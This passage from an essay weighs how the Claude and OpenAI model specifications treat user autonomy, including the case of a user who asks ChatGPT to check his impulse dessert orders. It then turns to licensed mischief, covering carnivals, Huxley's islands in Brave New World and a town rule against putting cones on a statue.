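Claude is meant to weigh most of these instructions against other considerations, which can outweigh autonomy. In terms of the town example, Anthropic has mostly added autonomy to the objective instead of setting a floor for it. A few protections are closer to floors. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but by default they cannot make it manipulate users against their interests, and it should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

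OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) said it aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible, and kept most default instructions easy to override to avoid paternalism. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

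Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes a case much like that of the woman who ordered cake every night. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks it for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask him one question, then place the order if he confirms it. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask.

He asked for the single question himself, and it adds only a little friction. His behaviour could not show whether he really wants the sweets, so the rule stipulates an answer. His earlier instruction makes him pause, but his later choice decides the outcome. Someone else might want the earlier instruction to win, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. The question will also be of little help to a man who says yes every night.

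The same principle applies elsewhere in the document. ChatGPT may help someone think again before sending a furious email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the person wants as a decision they have made. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers. The model can consider that this person once asked for predictable hours, as long as it tells them so and lets them correct it. This would help the school leaver choosing between accountancy and skydiving, who may have changed her mind about excitement since she last mentioned it.

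The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples are too easy, because several considerations all point to the same answer, so they teach the model little about hard cases. The man with the fondant illustrates this. Almost nobody would object to one question about a pudding, but it is less clear how many questions a model should ask someone who wants to stop taking his medication. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which the company had treated as matters of style.

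Both documents describe what the companies want, and models do not always behave accordingly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The companies can also rewrite the rules whenever they like, as OpenAI has just done. Still, the documents count against a general form of premise 2, because two leading developers aim to leave people free to make unwise choices, at least where the person choosing bears most of the risk. The documents contain much less about cases like the student who wants help putting a cone on a statue.

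### Licensed mischief

The student presents a difficulty for all these designs. If a planner sets aside a statue and an hour for him to put cones on it, he may lose interest, because part of the fun was that he wasn't supposed to do it. The objection is that a planner cannot provide mischief, because anything it provides is permitted.

Societies have often set time aside for disorder. Medieval towns held carnivals at which people mocked priests and magistrates, then went back to obeying them. The critic Terry Eagleton called carnival "a licensed affair in every sense", and thought it changed little because it was permitted. But permitted disorder does not always stay within limits. In 1580, the authorities in the French town of Romans permitted a carnival at which craftsmen who resented their taxes used the costumes and dances to threaten the rich. The town's leading citizens responded by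 killing the craftsmen's leader and many of his followers.

Aldous Huxley's World State has a more permanent arrangement for people who have become too individual to fit into the community. Mustapha Mond sends them to live on islands, where he says they will meet the most interesting men and women in the world. He was once offered an island himself but chose to become a Controller. When he banishes Helmholtz Watson, a writer tired of composing slogans, he lets him choose the climate. Helmholtz asks for a bad one because he thinks wind and storms will help him write, so Mond sends him to the Falkland Islands.

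Helmholtz doesn't seem to lose anything by having permission. He wants to write something powerful, and the authorities' permission doesn't make a poem about loneliness any worse. He can also argue, contradict himself and be miserable in the rain. If the objection were right about all the traits, his new life would be a sham, but it looks better than his old one.

The islands do end his influence on everyone except the other islanders. His old students will never read his poems, and no citizen will see him living differently and consider doing the same. Mond has kept the eccentrics but prevented the public benefit that Mill expected from them.

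The islands also fail to guarantee freedom, because Mond decides who goes. Bernard Marx, Helmholtz's friend, begs to stay but has to leave. John, the Savage, asks to go with them, and Mond refuses because he wants to continue experimenting on him. A planner with different aims could improve on this by letting anyone move to an island, come back, and publish what they wrote there. Mond could not allow that without risking the stability he values.

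Most of the traits, like Helmholtz's poetry, don't depend on a ban. The diner can have circular preferences in a restaurant that serves him whatever he asks for. The nurse regrets her missed evening whether or not the hospital approves of regret, and the man with the candles only needs people to leave him alone. Even the driver who takes the long way home may just like the view.

Defiance is the exception. Some mischief is defiant, but a lot of it is aimed at other people rather than at whoever runs the society. The office workers who wrapped a colleague's desk in foil needed him not to expect it. A planner that tolerated office pranks would not spoil this one unless it warned him.

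The town could keep its rule about the cone and enforce it gently. It has a real reason for the rule, because a council worker has to take the cone down, and a £5 fine would cover some of his time. The student would still be doing something he was not supposed to do. If the town kept the rule only so that students could enjoy breaking it, the students would be right to feel humoured.
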